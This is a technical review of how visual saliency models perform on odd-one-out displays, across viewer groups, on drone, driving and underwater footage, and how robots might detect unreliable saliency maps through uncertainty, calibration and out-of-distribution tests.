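Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues ran a larger test with 20 models in *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?* (2020). They generated 2,514 displays, each a seven-by-seven grid of items in which one differed from the rest in colour, orientation or size. Their program simulated a search by selecting the highest point of the saliency map, blanking out a small circle around it and moving to the next highest point until it reached the odd item.

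With 25 looks, most models missed more than half of the targets, which is worse than checking 25 of the 49 items in random order, which would find 51%. The hand-designed IMSIG was the only one to pass 80%, and only slightly. With 100 looks, three hand-designed models found over 90%, and *DeepGaze II* came close. Kotseruba and colleagues ran the same search on maps of real human fixations from 51 CAT2000 patterns and found 98% of the targets, after 13 looks on average. This comparison is rough because the displays were different.

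The team also collected 2,001 photographs of real odd items, such as a flower or an egg that differs from the others around it. The deep networks did much better on these than on the artificial displays, but they ranked the odd item above its neighbours in only 45% of the photographs, compared with 55% for the hand-designed models. SAM came first of the 20 models on the photographs but second to last on the artificial displays, possibly because it has learned a strong centre bias, which helps with photographs but not with targets placed at random on a grid. Both kinds of model had trouble with items that differed in something other than colour, and often gave part of the background a higher score than the odd item.

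Adding such pictures to the training data helped little, so their absence is probably not the only problem. When Kotseruba and colleagues added 1,200 of their photographs to the 10,000 that ML-Net learns from, it still found 46% of the artificial targets. With a similar share of extra photographs, the SALICON network improved from 68% to 72%. Adding artificial displays didn't help. The team suspects that the networks' design is part of the problem, and cites research in which far more training data also failed to bring networks up to human level on a related task, deciding whether two items are the same.

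This is fairly good evidence against the simplest explanation, but it comes from two networks and a modest number of extra images. Neither study tested DeepGaze IIE or DeepGaze MSDB, so we don't know whether newer models have the same weakness. The weakness could matter in practice because companies use saliency models when designing marketing materials, where the goal may be to make one product stand out from similar ones.

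### Does it matter who is looking?

Most models learn from the gaze of young adults. Among the datasets Borji lists, CAT2000's viewers were aged 18 to 27 and FIGRIM's were aged 17 to 33. There are reasons to expect older people to look at things differently. *Salience-based object prioritization during active viewing of naturalistic scenes* notes that sharpness of vision, contrast sensitivity and the size of the visual field all decline somewhat with age.

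In *Saliency models perform best for women's and young adults' fixations*, Strauch, Hoogerbrugge and colleagues (2023) tested this with an eye tracker in an Amsterdam science museum. They showed 2,607 visitors the same collage of people, animals and objects, with some empty sea and sky, for ten seconds. They had credible information on age and gender for 1,600 of these visitors, aged 6 to 59. They compared the fixations with the maps of 21 saliency models.

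The models scored higher for women than for men by an average NSS of 0.017, about 7% of the average model's score of 0.25. But a plain blob in the middle of the picture also scored higher for women, by 0.018. The women may have looked closer to the middle, in which case the gap is little evidence of a difference in what men and women find interesting.

The models also did well for people aged 18 to 29 and badly for those aged 54 to 59, with a difference of up to 0.10 between age groups. The hand-designed 1998 model by Itti, Koch and Niebur shows nearly the same pattern, and the models did about as well for people aged 48 to 53 as for those aged 18 to 23. Both results cast doubt on the explanation that models learn the habits of the young adults who supplied the training data. The oldest group had only 34 members, 82% of whom were men, so the low score for that group may partly be due to gender.

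Strauch and colleagues find larger age differences when they express each score as a share of the highest score a model could achieve for that group. By this measure, the models did 19 percentage points worse for children under 12 than for adults aged 24 to 29. Some of this gap may come from how they set the upper limit. They test a map of each group's fixations on those same fixations, and such a map fits more closely when it contains fewer people. The two smallest groups did have the highest limits.

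A single picture can show that a model's accuracy may depend on who is looking, but not how large the difference usually is or whether it usually favours the same people. In another picture, the objects that children like might also be the ones that models mark. The thousands of visitors don't solve this problem. Neither do the low p-values, because the study's statistical tests treat the 21 models as the sample and so show that the result is consistent across models for this picture. Strauch and colleagues call for replications with more images.

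*Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search* provides some further evidence, from people searching in virtual environments. In the most complex scenes, young adults looked at places that the 1998 model rated as slightly more salient than those older adults looked at, with average scores of 83.9% and 81.3%. In the simplest scenes, the two groups' scores were almost identical, at 86.3% and 86.0%.

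A viewer's task seems to matter more than their age or gender. *Task-dependence in scene perception* reports how much better *DeepGaze II* predicted fixations than a uniform map did when viewers had different tasks. The gain was about 0.7 bits per fixation when people guessed the country in which a picture was taken, 0.5 bits when they guessed the time, and 0.4 bits when they counted the people in it.

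## What happens when the camera is on a drone, a car or an underwater vehicle?

A photographer usually picks a subject, places it near the middle and holds the camera level, whereas a camera on a vehicle points wherever the vehicle points. A person seen from a drone may be a dot with a shadow, and a pedestrian about to step into the road is often at the edge of a car camera's frame. Speed and vibration blur the image, and turns tilt it. These differences are covariate and prior shifts, so better features and a corrected center bias could in principle deal with them.

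A vehicle's task can also change which parts of a scene a saliency model should highlight. Someone looking at a photograph of a street can linger on a shop sign, while a driver has to check the junction. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) notes general agreement that a driver's task affects gaze more than the visual prominence of objects does. How much a model's training labels reflect the task depends on how researchers record gaze.

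### Ground-level models on aerial video

Fu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Model-guided Multi-path Knowledge Aggregation for Aerial Saliency Prediction*, built AVS1K, a dataset of 1,000 short drone clips from the internet, totalling 1.6 hours. The clips show buildings, people, vehicles and other subjects such as boats and animals. Twenty-four people watched without a task, on a monitor 75 centimetres away, using a chin rest to keep their heads still, and 17 to 20 of them saw each clip. In the saliency map for a frame, each fixation is a blurred spot that fades within a few tenths of a second.

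The team first tested ten hand-designed models on AVS1K and on DHF1K, a dataset of everyday videos filmed from the ground. All ten had a lower AUC but a higher NSS on the aerial videos, where NSS averaged 1.23 compared with 0.86 on DHF1K. Fu and colleagues suggest that small targets stand out from their surroundings when seen from above. That may be right, but NSS also rises when viewers agree more with one another, so the higher scores don't prove that the models work better on aerial videos.

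The table shows two of the deep networks before and after fine-tuning on AVS1K, along with two models that had no training on aerial video.

| Model | Training on aerial video | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVA, trained on DHF1K | No | 0.807 | 0.610 | 1.071 |
| DVA | Yes | 0.864 | 0.761 | 2.044 |
| SalNet, trained on DHF1K | No | 0.754 | 0.617 | 0.980 |
| SalNet | Yes | 0.797 | 0.769 | 1.835 |
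| HFT (hand-designed) | No | 0.789 | 0.715 | 1.671 |
| iSEEL (deep features) | No | 0.801 | 0.767 | 1.974 |

DVA and SalNet scored little more than half as high on NSS without aerial training as with it. Without it, they also scored clearly lower on NSS and shuffled AUC than HFT, although HFT's rules were not fitted to any videos. Fu and colleagues conclude that models generalise poorly between ground-level and aerial views.

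The last row shows that this conclusion is too broad. The team couldn't retrain iSEEL, because it works on features computed in advance, yet its NSS was only 3% below that of the fine-tuned DVA. So a model can go from ground-level to aerial footage without losing half its score, and something about the two networks' training on DHF1K probably made them transfer less well.

Much of the ground-trained DVA network's remaining accuracy on aerial views may have come from center bias, its tendency to favor the middle of the frame. Without aerial training, DVA's margin over chance was 16% smaller on ordinary AUC but 58% smaller on shuffled AUC, which corrects for center bias.

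In the opposite direction, DVA trained on AVS1K had an NSS of 1.43 on DHF1K. DVA's NSS on DHF1K in the paper's benchmark table is 2.01, so the loss was roughly 30%, although the two scores apparently come from different parts of the dataset.

The team's own network, MM-Net, is designed to transfer knowledge from ground-level saliency models. Each of its three branches is trained to imitate a different hand-designed model before training on real fixations. This raised NSS only from 2.087 to 2.110, and adding motion information raised it to 2.133. Training on real aerial fixations helped far more, raising DVA's NSS by almost a full point.

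AVS1K's videos resemble photography more than the footage from many drone flights does, because somebody steered each drone towards something worth filming and chose to upload the result. A drone that surveys a field in straight lines doesn't frame anything. AVS1K's viewers also weren't asked to search for anything, so a saliency map learned from them may favour a bright boat over the swimmer that a rescue drone is supposed to find. More fine-tuning on AVS1K wouldn't correct this, because the labels contain the same preference.

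### What a driver's gaze records

One of the two ways researchers collect drivers' gaze is to record it on real roads. For DR(eye)VE, eight drivers wore eye trackers, which gave six hours of video from 74 drives. The drivers had to steer, so their gaze reflects the task of driving. But each drive has gaze from only one driver, who looks at one thing at a time, and sometimes at trees or buildings.

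The other way is to show people driving videos in a laboratory. Xia, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) for BDD-A, a dataset of 1,232 ten-second clips of braking in busy areas. They asked 45 people with driving experience to imagine they were driving instructors and to press a key whenever they would warn the student. At least four people watched each clip, and the team combined their gaze into one map. The traffic is much denser than in DR(eye)VE, with an average of 4.4 cars per frame compared with 1.0.

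To compare the methods, the team recorded laboratory gaze for 200 clips from DR(eye)VE. The laboratory maps covered more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the maps from the road. When other people had to choose which of the two maps was closer to where a good driver would look, they picked the laboratory map in 71% of trials.

This doesn't settle which labels are better, because a viewer in a laboratory sees only what the camera recorded. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) compared the gaze in DR(eye)VE with that in MAAD, for which other people watched the same videos on a monitor. The two looked similar when the driver had right of way. When the driver had to yield, the gaze recorded on the road also clustered at both sides of the frame, as drivers checked mirrors and side windows, while the laboratory viewers kept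 looking near the middle. The laboratory viewers couldn't check side streets outside the camera's field of view, which was at most 120 degrees.

This affects the scores as well. Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained and tested several networks on each dataset separately, and sorted the errors by what the car was doing. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where p is the map of recorded gaze and q is the prediction. It is 0 for a perfect match, and it grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to places where people looked. These are the results for SCOUT, their own network, without any information about the task:

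| Situation | DR(eye)VE (on the road) | BDD-A (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping speed and lane | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Turning or changing lanes at steady speed | 1.61 | 1.11 |
| Junction without signals, right of way | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Junction without signals, must yield | 3.11 | 1.25 |

On DR(eye)VE, the error was almost three times as large at junctions where the driver had to yield as at those where the driver had right of way. On BDD-A, it was only a quarter larger. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that the task was easier for the network on BDD-A because the laboratory viewers looked at the middle in both situations. If so, the error on BDD-A is low partly because its labels leave out the side street, and a car that used the network's saliency map to decide where to look would not look there either.

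Kotseruba and Tsotsos mainly blame the recordings for the networks' errors during maneuvers such as turns and lane changes. When a driver turns to look out of a side window, the gaze falls outside the image, and DR(eye)VE can at best mark the nearest edge. The network then has to learn that an empty strip of road is salient. Turns and lane changes are also rare, making up at most 7% of the frames in any of the datasets Kotseruba and Tsotsos annotated, but they found no significant correlation between how common a situation was and how well the networks did. Other traffic doesn't explain the errors either, because only about a quarter of the turning and yielding scenes involved a conflicting vehicle.

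Scores from different driving datasets can't be compared directly, as results on a third dataset, LBW, show. SCOUT's overall KL divergence was much better on LBW than on DR(eye)VE (0.31 versus 1.07), but its NSS was much worse (0.27 versus 3.89). Each ground-truth map in LBW spreads a single fixation over a large part of the image, so an imprecise prediction overlaps with it easily.

Even a perfect recording of eye movements shows where drivers looked, not where they should have looked to stay safe. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) makes this point with an example from BDD-A in which the attention map misses an oncoming car that deserved attention.

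### Moving between driving datasets

The cleanest figures come from Qi, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Unsupervised Attention Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. They trained the same network separately on BDD-A, on DADA-2000 and on SALICON's everyday photographs, and tested each version on the other datasets. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *DADA-2000*, had collected 2,000 videos of 54 kinds of accidents for the second of these. The scores are correlations between the predicted and recorded maps, with 1 for a perfect match:

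| Trained on | Tested on BDD-A | Tested on DADA-2000 | Tested on DR(eye)VE | Tested on SALICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-A | 0.657 | 0.447 | 0.535 | 0.318 |
| DADA-2000 | 0.543 | 0.504 | 0.484 | 0.351 |
| SALICON | 0.287 | 0.247 | 0.277 | 0.552 |

The network lost 11% of its score when moved between the two driving datasets, BDD-A and DADA-2000, in one direction and 17% in the other, even though the datasets differ in their videos and in the events they show. It lost more than half its score when moved from photographs to driving. The change from looking at pictures to driving is a much greater obstacle than the change from one driving dataset to another.

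This comparison includes no version trained on DR(eye)VE, so the exact loss on that dataset is unknown. It can't have been large for the version trained on BDD-A, which reached a correlation of 0.535 there. Qi and colleagues list a slightly lower correlation, 0.52, for Multi-Branch, a network trained on DR(eye)VE itself.

In 2017, Xia and colleagues took a network trained on DR(eye)VE and tested it on BDD-A without further training. Its KL divergence was 1.95, worse than the 1.50 for a fixed map that ignored the image and averaged the gaze in the training videos. On frames where people's gaze departed strongly from the usual pattern, the figures were 2.63 and 1.87. The network's correlation over all frames was slightly better than the fixed map's, at 0.50 compared with 0.46, which suggests that its predictions were often roughly right but far too confident.

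Xia and colleagues say that networks trained on DR(eye)VE tend to become detectors of the vanishing point, the spot where the road meets the horizon. This works on a quiet road, where drivers look there most of the time, but in city traffic the network misses cyclists. A network trained on BDD-A has seen both busy streets and plain lane-following, so more of what it learned applies on a quiet road. This would explain why transfer works better from BDD-A to DR(eye)VE than in the other direction, although the networks in the two studies also differ in design.

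Xia and colleagues fine-tuned their own network before testing it on DR(eye)VE, because BDD-A has no motorways, where drivers look further ahead. They used about half an hour of DR(eye)VE video with gaze recorded in the laboratory, so nobody had to drive the route again. The fine-tuned network performed about as well as the one trained on DR(eye)VE, with a KL divergence of 1.72 compared with 1.76 and a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.54.

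Newer models for photographs still predict drivers' gaze poorly. *Where, What, Why* (2025) pools several driver-gaze datasets and tests *DeepGaze IIE* on them without adaptation. In normal driving, *DeepGaze IIE* had an NSS of 1.38, compared with 4.30 for ERFNet, a network trained on driving data. Their AUCs were close, at 0.887 and 0.923. AUC measures how well a map ranks the pixels, and a map can rank them well but be far too spread out for drivers, who concentrate on a small part of the road. Adjusting center bias and blur might therefore remove some of the gap, as it did for photographs, but the comparison doesn't include this adjustment.

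LLada, a larger model from the same paper, was trained on the pooled data. Its KL divergence was 30% lower than that of the best specialised model on DR(eye)VE, 21% lower on BDD-A and 5% lower on DADA-2000. However, the pool includes training data from all three datasets, so the results don't show how well LLada would do on roads unlike those in the pool.

The driving datasets DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, MAAD and LBW all come from Europe and North America. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) introduces UD-FSG, a dataset recorded in dense city traffic with many kinds of road users, and notes that LBW has light traffic, mostly cars and trucks. In *SGAP-Gaze* (2026), which uses the same recordings as UD-FSG, drivers' gaze also reaches the far left and right of the frame. Both papers estimate gaze from images of the driver's face, so neither measures how a saliency model trained on quieter roads would perform in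 this traffic. The old complaint about vanishing points also persists in *From Scene to Object* (2026), which says that existing datasets still encourage models to learn a fixed pattern of attention for the whole scene, with little connection to the task.

### Blur, noise and unusual moments

Qi and colleagues also added noise, motion blur, compression, fog and snow to the test images of three driving datasets. The networks had trained only on clean images. On BDD-A, three of them had almost the same accuracy to begin with and very different accuracy afterwards (the scores are correlations):

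| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Branch | 0.570 | 0.173 | 0.428 | 0.553 |
| Network by Xia and colleagues | 0.568 | 0.404 | 0.482 | 0.563 |
| DADA | 0.551 | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.546 |

Fog did the least harm and noise did the most, as with the camouflaged objects in *COD10K-C*. But the labels again come from the clean images, and drivers in real fog may well search closer to the car than these labels indicate.

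Noise lowered Multi-Branch's correlation on DR(eye)VE only from 0.505 to 0.501, although it destroyed most of the model's accuracy on BDD-A. The small loss isn't necessarily a good sign, because the network may have depended less on the image on DR(eye)VE. A model that always marks the end of the road would be unaffected by noise, but it would not respond to pedestrians either.

An average score over all frames also hides weaker performance in the moments that matter most. Qi and colleagues selected the BDD-A frames where gaze differed most from the average map. Their earlier network's correlation was 0.627 on all frames but 0.484 on these. Drivers mostly look away from the usual spot for a reason, such as a car door opening or a motorcycle coming from the side.

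### Under water

None of the drone or car results covers how water changes an image. Water absorbs red light much faster than blue. If it absorbed 30% of the red light and 2% of the blue in every metre, 17% of the red and 90% of the blue would remain after five metres. A red valve that stands out at arm's length would therefore look dark and bluish from across a tank. Underwater, unlike in an office, the valve's apparent colour depends on its distance. A model with simple colour features, like the ENSTA team's first forests, could easily learn the valve's colour at one distance and miss the valve at another.

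Murky water adds a second problem, because particles scatter light into the camera. A standard description of the effect is

I = J t + B (1 − t),

where J is the brightness the object would have in clear water, B is the brightness of the water itself, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The difference between the object and a background at the same distance shrinks by the factor t. If it was 0.20 in clear water and t is 0.3, it falls to 0.06. Software can stretch the contrast again, but that multiplies the camera's noise by the same amount. So the mild effect of artificial fog on other models is weak evidence about a dim and murky harbour, where noise comes with the haze.

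Islam and colleagues designed the saliency model SVAM for underwater robots. Training on underwater pictures deals with the general blue-green tint, but the tint and murk also vary between sites, and can change in the same harbour after a storm. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses between sites would require a comparison like the one Kümmerer and colleagues made between photograph collections.

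Distance can also make an error last when a vehicle uses its saliency map to choose where to go. The valve might get a low score from eight metres and a high one from two. A vehicle whose route passes the valve would soon correct the error, but one steered by the map may never get close enough to do so.

### When a wrong map reaches the robot's decisions

The drone and driving scores above all compare one map with another. Fu and colleagues didn't fly a drone with any of their maps, and the tests between driving datasets didn't involve a car that had to brake. These studies measure the loss of saliency accuracy well, but they don't measure its effect on the vehicle's task. If NSS falls by half, a drone might miss half the people it is searching for, or it might just draw slightly larger blobs around all of them.

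Qi and colleagues come closest to closing this gap. They built a simplified driving task in which a program uses the predicted attention map to choose regions of the image, then decides from those regions what the car should do and why. They report that the attention map helped the program understand the scene. In describing the experiment, though, they give no scores and don't mention testing a map trained in the wrong setting.

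Without such measurements, the best way to judge the damage is to look at how the robot uses the map. A robot that discards low-scoring regions, as the ENSTA system does when it drops the box around an object, can't recover what was in them. Taking more pictures may not help, because a shift in setting makes the errors alike from frame to frame. A swimmer who scores too low because people look tiny from the drone's height will score too low in every frame. If the errors were independent, a drone with a 50% chance of spotting the swimmer in each of ten frames would miss the swimmer in all ten on only about one flight in a thousand.

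A more careful design uses the map only to decide what to examine first. The recogniser starts with the high-scoring regions and works down to the rest, so a wrong map only delays recognition if there is enough time to examine everything. On a car that must react within a fraction of a second, the recogniser may never reach the low-scoring regions, which has the same effect as discarding them.

Down-weighting is common where a robot combines evidence from many places, for example in mapping. A mapping program follows hundreds of points from frame to frame and estimates the camera movement that best explains how they shift. It can give each point a weight wᵢ and minimise Σ wᵢ eᵢ², where eᵢ is the distance between where point i should appear and where it does. Attention-SLAM (Li et al., 2020) takes these weights from predicted gaze.

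Suppose a robot estimates its sideways position by averaging 100 points, each with a random error of 10 centimetres. The saliency map gives a high score to 20 points on a bus and a low score to 80 on the buildings around it.

| Treatment of the 80 points | Typical error if the bus is parked | Added error if the bus moves 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight as the bus | 1.0 cm | 10 cm |
| A tenth of the weight | 1.6 cm | 36 cm |
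| Discarded | 2.2 cm | 50 cm |

Down-weighting the buildings does little harm while the bus is parked. If the bus drives off, the robot's estimate of its own motion will include much of the bus's movement, even though the robot kept all the points. People tend to look at things that move, so a gaze model could favour the wrong points. With down-weighting, the program can still detect the error, because the 80 points on the buildings no longer fit the estimate, and it can then correct the weights. If it had discarded those points, it would have only the ones on the bus, which are perfectly consistent with one another and so wouldn't reveal the error.

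Center bias causes trouble here even when the gaze prediction is accurate, and Attention-SLAM had to deal with it. When a robot drives straight ahead, points near the middle of the image hardly move. After the robot advances one metre, a point that was 10 metres ahead has shifted by about 3 pixels if it started 30 pixels from the middle, and by about 33 pixels if it started 300 pixels from it. The outer points are therefore the most useful for estimating how far the robot has driven, but a saliency map with a strong center bias gives them the least weight.

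Some robots pass the saliency map to a policy, the learned program that chooses their movements. ViSaRL, for instance, uses human saliency to guide the policy's learning. If the policy receives the full image as well as the map, a cup missing from the map is still visible in the image. Whether the robot would reach for it depends on how much the policy came to rely on the map during training. If the map was always right during training, the policy may not have learned to find cups without it.

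## Can a robot tell that its saliency map has become unreliable?

A robot can detect some failures of its saliency map, but every known check misses some kinds. Examining the map alone rarely reveals a failure. In an unfamiliar house, an object map still has bright patches with sharp borders, and a fixation map still has a few smooth peaks and probabilities that add up to one. To tell that a patch is in the wrong place, the robot would need a correct map of the same scene, which it doesn't have.

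Simple statistics are ambiguous too. If the map marked 20% of the pixels in the office but marks only 5% in the house, the house may be tidier, or the model may be missing three quarters of the objects. Stability from frame to frame doesn't show that the map is reliable either, since it may contain the same error every time.

The robot therefore needs another signal that changes when the map goes wrong. Researchers have tried the model's uncertainty, the resemblance between new images and the training data, a second network that predicts failures, and a second sensor. Most of this work on saliency models uses uncertainty. The evidence discussed here for resemblance tests and failure predictors comes from other vision tasks, such as estimating distance.

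### Disagreement among several models

If several networks learn the same task and then disagree about a pixel, at least one of them is wrong. *Dense Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) uses such disagreement to separate two kinds of uncertainty in maps of salient objects. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, for example because annotators draw an object's border in slightly different places, and more training data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, so a larger or more varied dataset would reduce it. Moving a robot to a new building should raise the epistemic uncertainty.

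Both parts can be calculated from entropy. For a pixel with score s, the entropy is

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂ (1 − s),

which is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and 0 at a score of 0 or 1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average score. The aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is what remains after subtracting it from the total. With four networks, three pixels might look like this:

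| Scores from the four networks | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first pixel could lie on the edge of a chair. A pixel like the second should trigger a warning. If the third belongs to a toy chest that all four networks miss, the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the robot gets no warning.

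Networks that share the cause of an error are likely to miss the same chest. The "deep ensemble" that Zhang and colleagues tested had five separate output stages on top of one shared feature network. The ENSTA forest has a similar weakness. Disagreement among its 50 trees could be measured with little extra computation, but they all use the same 1,024 features, so if dark wood produces misleading features, every tree receives them.

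The comparison also included Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each of several passes and compares the results. This needs only one trained network, but the repeated passes multiply the computing time. Accuracy changed little on the DUTS test images, where the F-measure (related to F1) was 0.842 for the plain network, 0.854 with dropout and 0.828 with the five output stages. Aleatoric uncertainty was concentrated along object borders, and epistemic uncertainty covered smaller, difficult regions. The paper argues that images from outside the training distribution are a good test of such estimates, but it reports no results on such images.

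Results from other tasks are mixed at best. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) compares detectors trained on 70,000 frames of driving video and concludes that ensembles and dropout improved the uncertainty estimates too little to justify the extra computation. The detectors may have had little epistemic uncertainty left after so much training data, so the result could be different on unfamiliar roads. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) reports that in depth estimation, dropout and ensembles predicted almost no failures unless the researchers calibrated them first.

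### Several maps for one image

A single network can also produce a range of maps. *UC-Net* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) does this for images with depth data. Its network takes a short list of random numbers as an extra input, and each new draw gives a slightly different saliency map. The network learns to set the spread of the draws based on the image. The final map comes from a majority vote among binary versions of the sampled maps.

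The spread is meant to imitate disagreement between human annotators. But the datasets usually supply only one map per image, so the team had to create the alternatives. They covered the salient object with the dataset's average colour, ran an existing saliency model on the result, and used its output as another possible annotation. They repeated this three times per image. Much of the variety that the network learns therefore comes from another model's predictions of what is salient once the main object is covered.

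This spread among samples can help a robot identify other objects a person might have picked, but it is a poor sign that the setting has changed. The samples differ most when an image contains several plausible objects, so a cluttered desk in the robot's own office could produce a wide spread. In an unfamiliar hallway, the samples could all agree and still miss the only box. According to the 2021 comparison, samples from models of this type can't measure epistemic uncertainty because each model has a single fixed set of weights.

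The extended version, *Uncertainty Inspired RGB-D Saliency Detection* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2020), replaces the covering trick with a simpler training schedule. It also discusses posterior collapse, in which the network's output no longer depends on the random input. Every draw then gives the same map, so a robot that treated a small spread as a sign of safety would never get an alarm.

*A General Divergence Modeling Strategy for Salient Object Detection* (2021) also aims for maps that reflect differences between people. *Dense Uncertainty Estimation via an Ensemble-based Conditional Latent Variable Model* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) combines random inputs with an ensemble to capture epistemic uncertainty as well. It reports reliable estimates for camouflaged objects, which are a hard task, but a hard image from a familiar dataset is different from a new setting.

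### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar images

An uncertainty estimate is easier to act on if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 80% of the pixels that score 0.8 in an object map should belong to objects. If only 60% do, the model is overconfident.

Networks for salient object detection can be overconfident even on standard benchmarks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Calibrated Salient Object Detection*, defined the confidence at a pixel as the larger of s and 1 − s. They sorted the pixels into 12 groups by score and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. For DGRL, one of the leading networks at the time, the two differed clearly on DUTS. Their calibration measure is the average difference, weighted by the number of pixels n_m in each group m:

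C = Σ (n_m / n) |acc_m − conf_m|.

A common way to reduce overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output z by a number T before converting it into a score:

s′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)).

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The team computed a separate T for each pixel from the disagreement among several output stages, so that uncertain pixels' scores moved further towards 0.5. This can't correct the map, though. With T = 2, a toy chest's score rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and a robot that keeps only pixels above 0.5 still misses it.

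Comparing confidence with accuracy doesn't work for fixations, because even the most salient pixel attracts only a tiny share of them. *DeepGaze IIE* introduces a different test, which sorts the pixels by predicted probability and divides the image into areas that should each receive the same number of fixations. With four areas, each should receive a quarter of the fixations, even though the most salient may be a small patch around a face and the least salient may cover most of the background. If the patch around the face receives less than a quarter, the model is overconfident.

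The researchers trained networks on SALICON and MIT1003. Each had a fixed feature network (or "backbone") that had already learned to recognise objects. They then tested the networks, without further training, on two other photograph collections, PASCAL-S and Toronto. The networks with a single backbone were fairly well calibrated on held-out MIT1003 images, but strongly overconfident on both new collections.

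*DeepGaze IIE* averages the predictions of twelve networks, three for each of four backbones. It was slightly underconfident on MIT1003 and almost perfectly calibrated on the new datasets. It was also more accurate, reaching 99% of the estimated achievable information gain on PASCAL-S and 95% on Toronto.

Averaging only works if the networks are different enough. Averaged networks with the same backbone remained overconfident on the new collections. The paper attributes this to each network relying too heavily on certain backbone features that happen to correlate with fixations on MIT1003. These features differ between backbones, so averaging networks with different backbones partly cancels out their mistakes. Ensembles that save computation by sharing a backbone, such as five output stages on one backbone, may therefore remain overconfident too, although nobody in these studies ran the same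 calibration test on object maps. Running four backbones instead of one could cut the number of images a robot processes per second to about a quarter.

On MIT1003, most of the gain in accuracy also came from adding backbones. The best single-backbone networks averaged 1.038 bits per fixation. Combining one network from each of the four backbones raised this to 1.129 bits, and using three from each raised it only to 1.133.

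Good calibration on two new collections doesn't guarantee it on a third. PASCAL-S and Toronto aren't very different from MIT1003, and the calibration test didn't include CAT2000, where Kümmerer and colleagues measured only 0.315 bits for *DeepGaze IIE*, compared with 0.522 for their fully trained model. Their priority scaling, k, controls how peaked the map is, as 1/T does. A model with good features can therefore become overconfident because the new viewers spread their gaze more evenly, and a robot couldn't detect this from the image.

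Recalibrating the model in its original environment doesn't solve the problem. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found on three tasks that calibrating uncertainty on familiar data can make the estimates worse on unfamiliar data, especially if the model has overfitted to its training set. In a new setting, the uncalibrated estimates better indicated where the predictions were wrong.

### How a calibrated map can miss an object

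Calibration is an average over many pixels, so a map's scores can be calibrated overall but badly wrong about a particular object. Suppose a robot's map scores 10,000 pixels in the new house at 0.1 each, and exactly 1,000 of them belong to objects. These scores are perfectly calibrated. But if all 1,000 pixels belong to one toy chest, the map gives every pixel on the chest only a 10% chance of belonging to an object.

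Errors on different images can also cancel out, because the fixation test averages over a whole dataset. If the most salient area receives 15% of the fixations in half of the images and 35% in the other half, the average is the correct 25%, although the model is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

Robots look for whole objects, while these tests count pixels. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) shows that models with calibrated pixels become less calibrated as the region gets larger. If a region has 1,000 pixels, each with a 1% chance of being part of an object, a robot that treats them as independent will calculate the probability that the region is empty as 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. But nearby pixels tend to be either all part of an object or all empty, so the region could easily be empty 99% of the time. In the paper's tests,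 recalibrating two object detectors for regions of one size worked almost perfectly, but the benefit disappeared for regions of other sizes.

### Does the image resemble the training data?

Instead of examining the output, a robot can check whether its input is unusual. This is called out-of-distribution detection. A simple version for the ENSTA system would store the average feature vector μ of the training cells and a matrix C that describes how the features vary together. For a new cell with features v, the program would compute

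D² = (v − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ).

D is large if v differs from the average in a direction in which the training features hardly varied. One could set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of D for cells from new frames of the home building, which fixes the false alarm rate there at 5% per cell.

This summary is crude if the training data fall into distinct clusters, such as floors, walls and chairs. Comparing each new cell with every stored sample would be more precise but very slow. With 100,000 samples, 1,200 cells and 1,024 features, it would take over 120 billion multiplications per frame, about a hundred times as many as computing D. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) describes a related method that stores features from a calibration set, so the system doesn't have to process those images again.

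An unfamiliar image doesn't always produce a wrong map, and a familiar one can, so the test can both raise false alarms and miss errors. A patterned rug may trigger a warning even if the map scores it correctly. Fixation models can do well on greyscale crops that look nothing like most of their training data. If a robot's new job is to collect mugs, an office chair still looks familiar, so the test gives no warning that the chair should no longer be salient.

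It is also harder to define an unfamiliar image for a saliency model than for a network that names objects. The naming network is outside its training distribution when it is given a kind of object it has no name for, but a saliency model has no list of kinds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images are unfamiliar to a saliency model when their appearance or context differs from that of the training images, which is a matter of degree.

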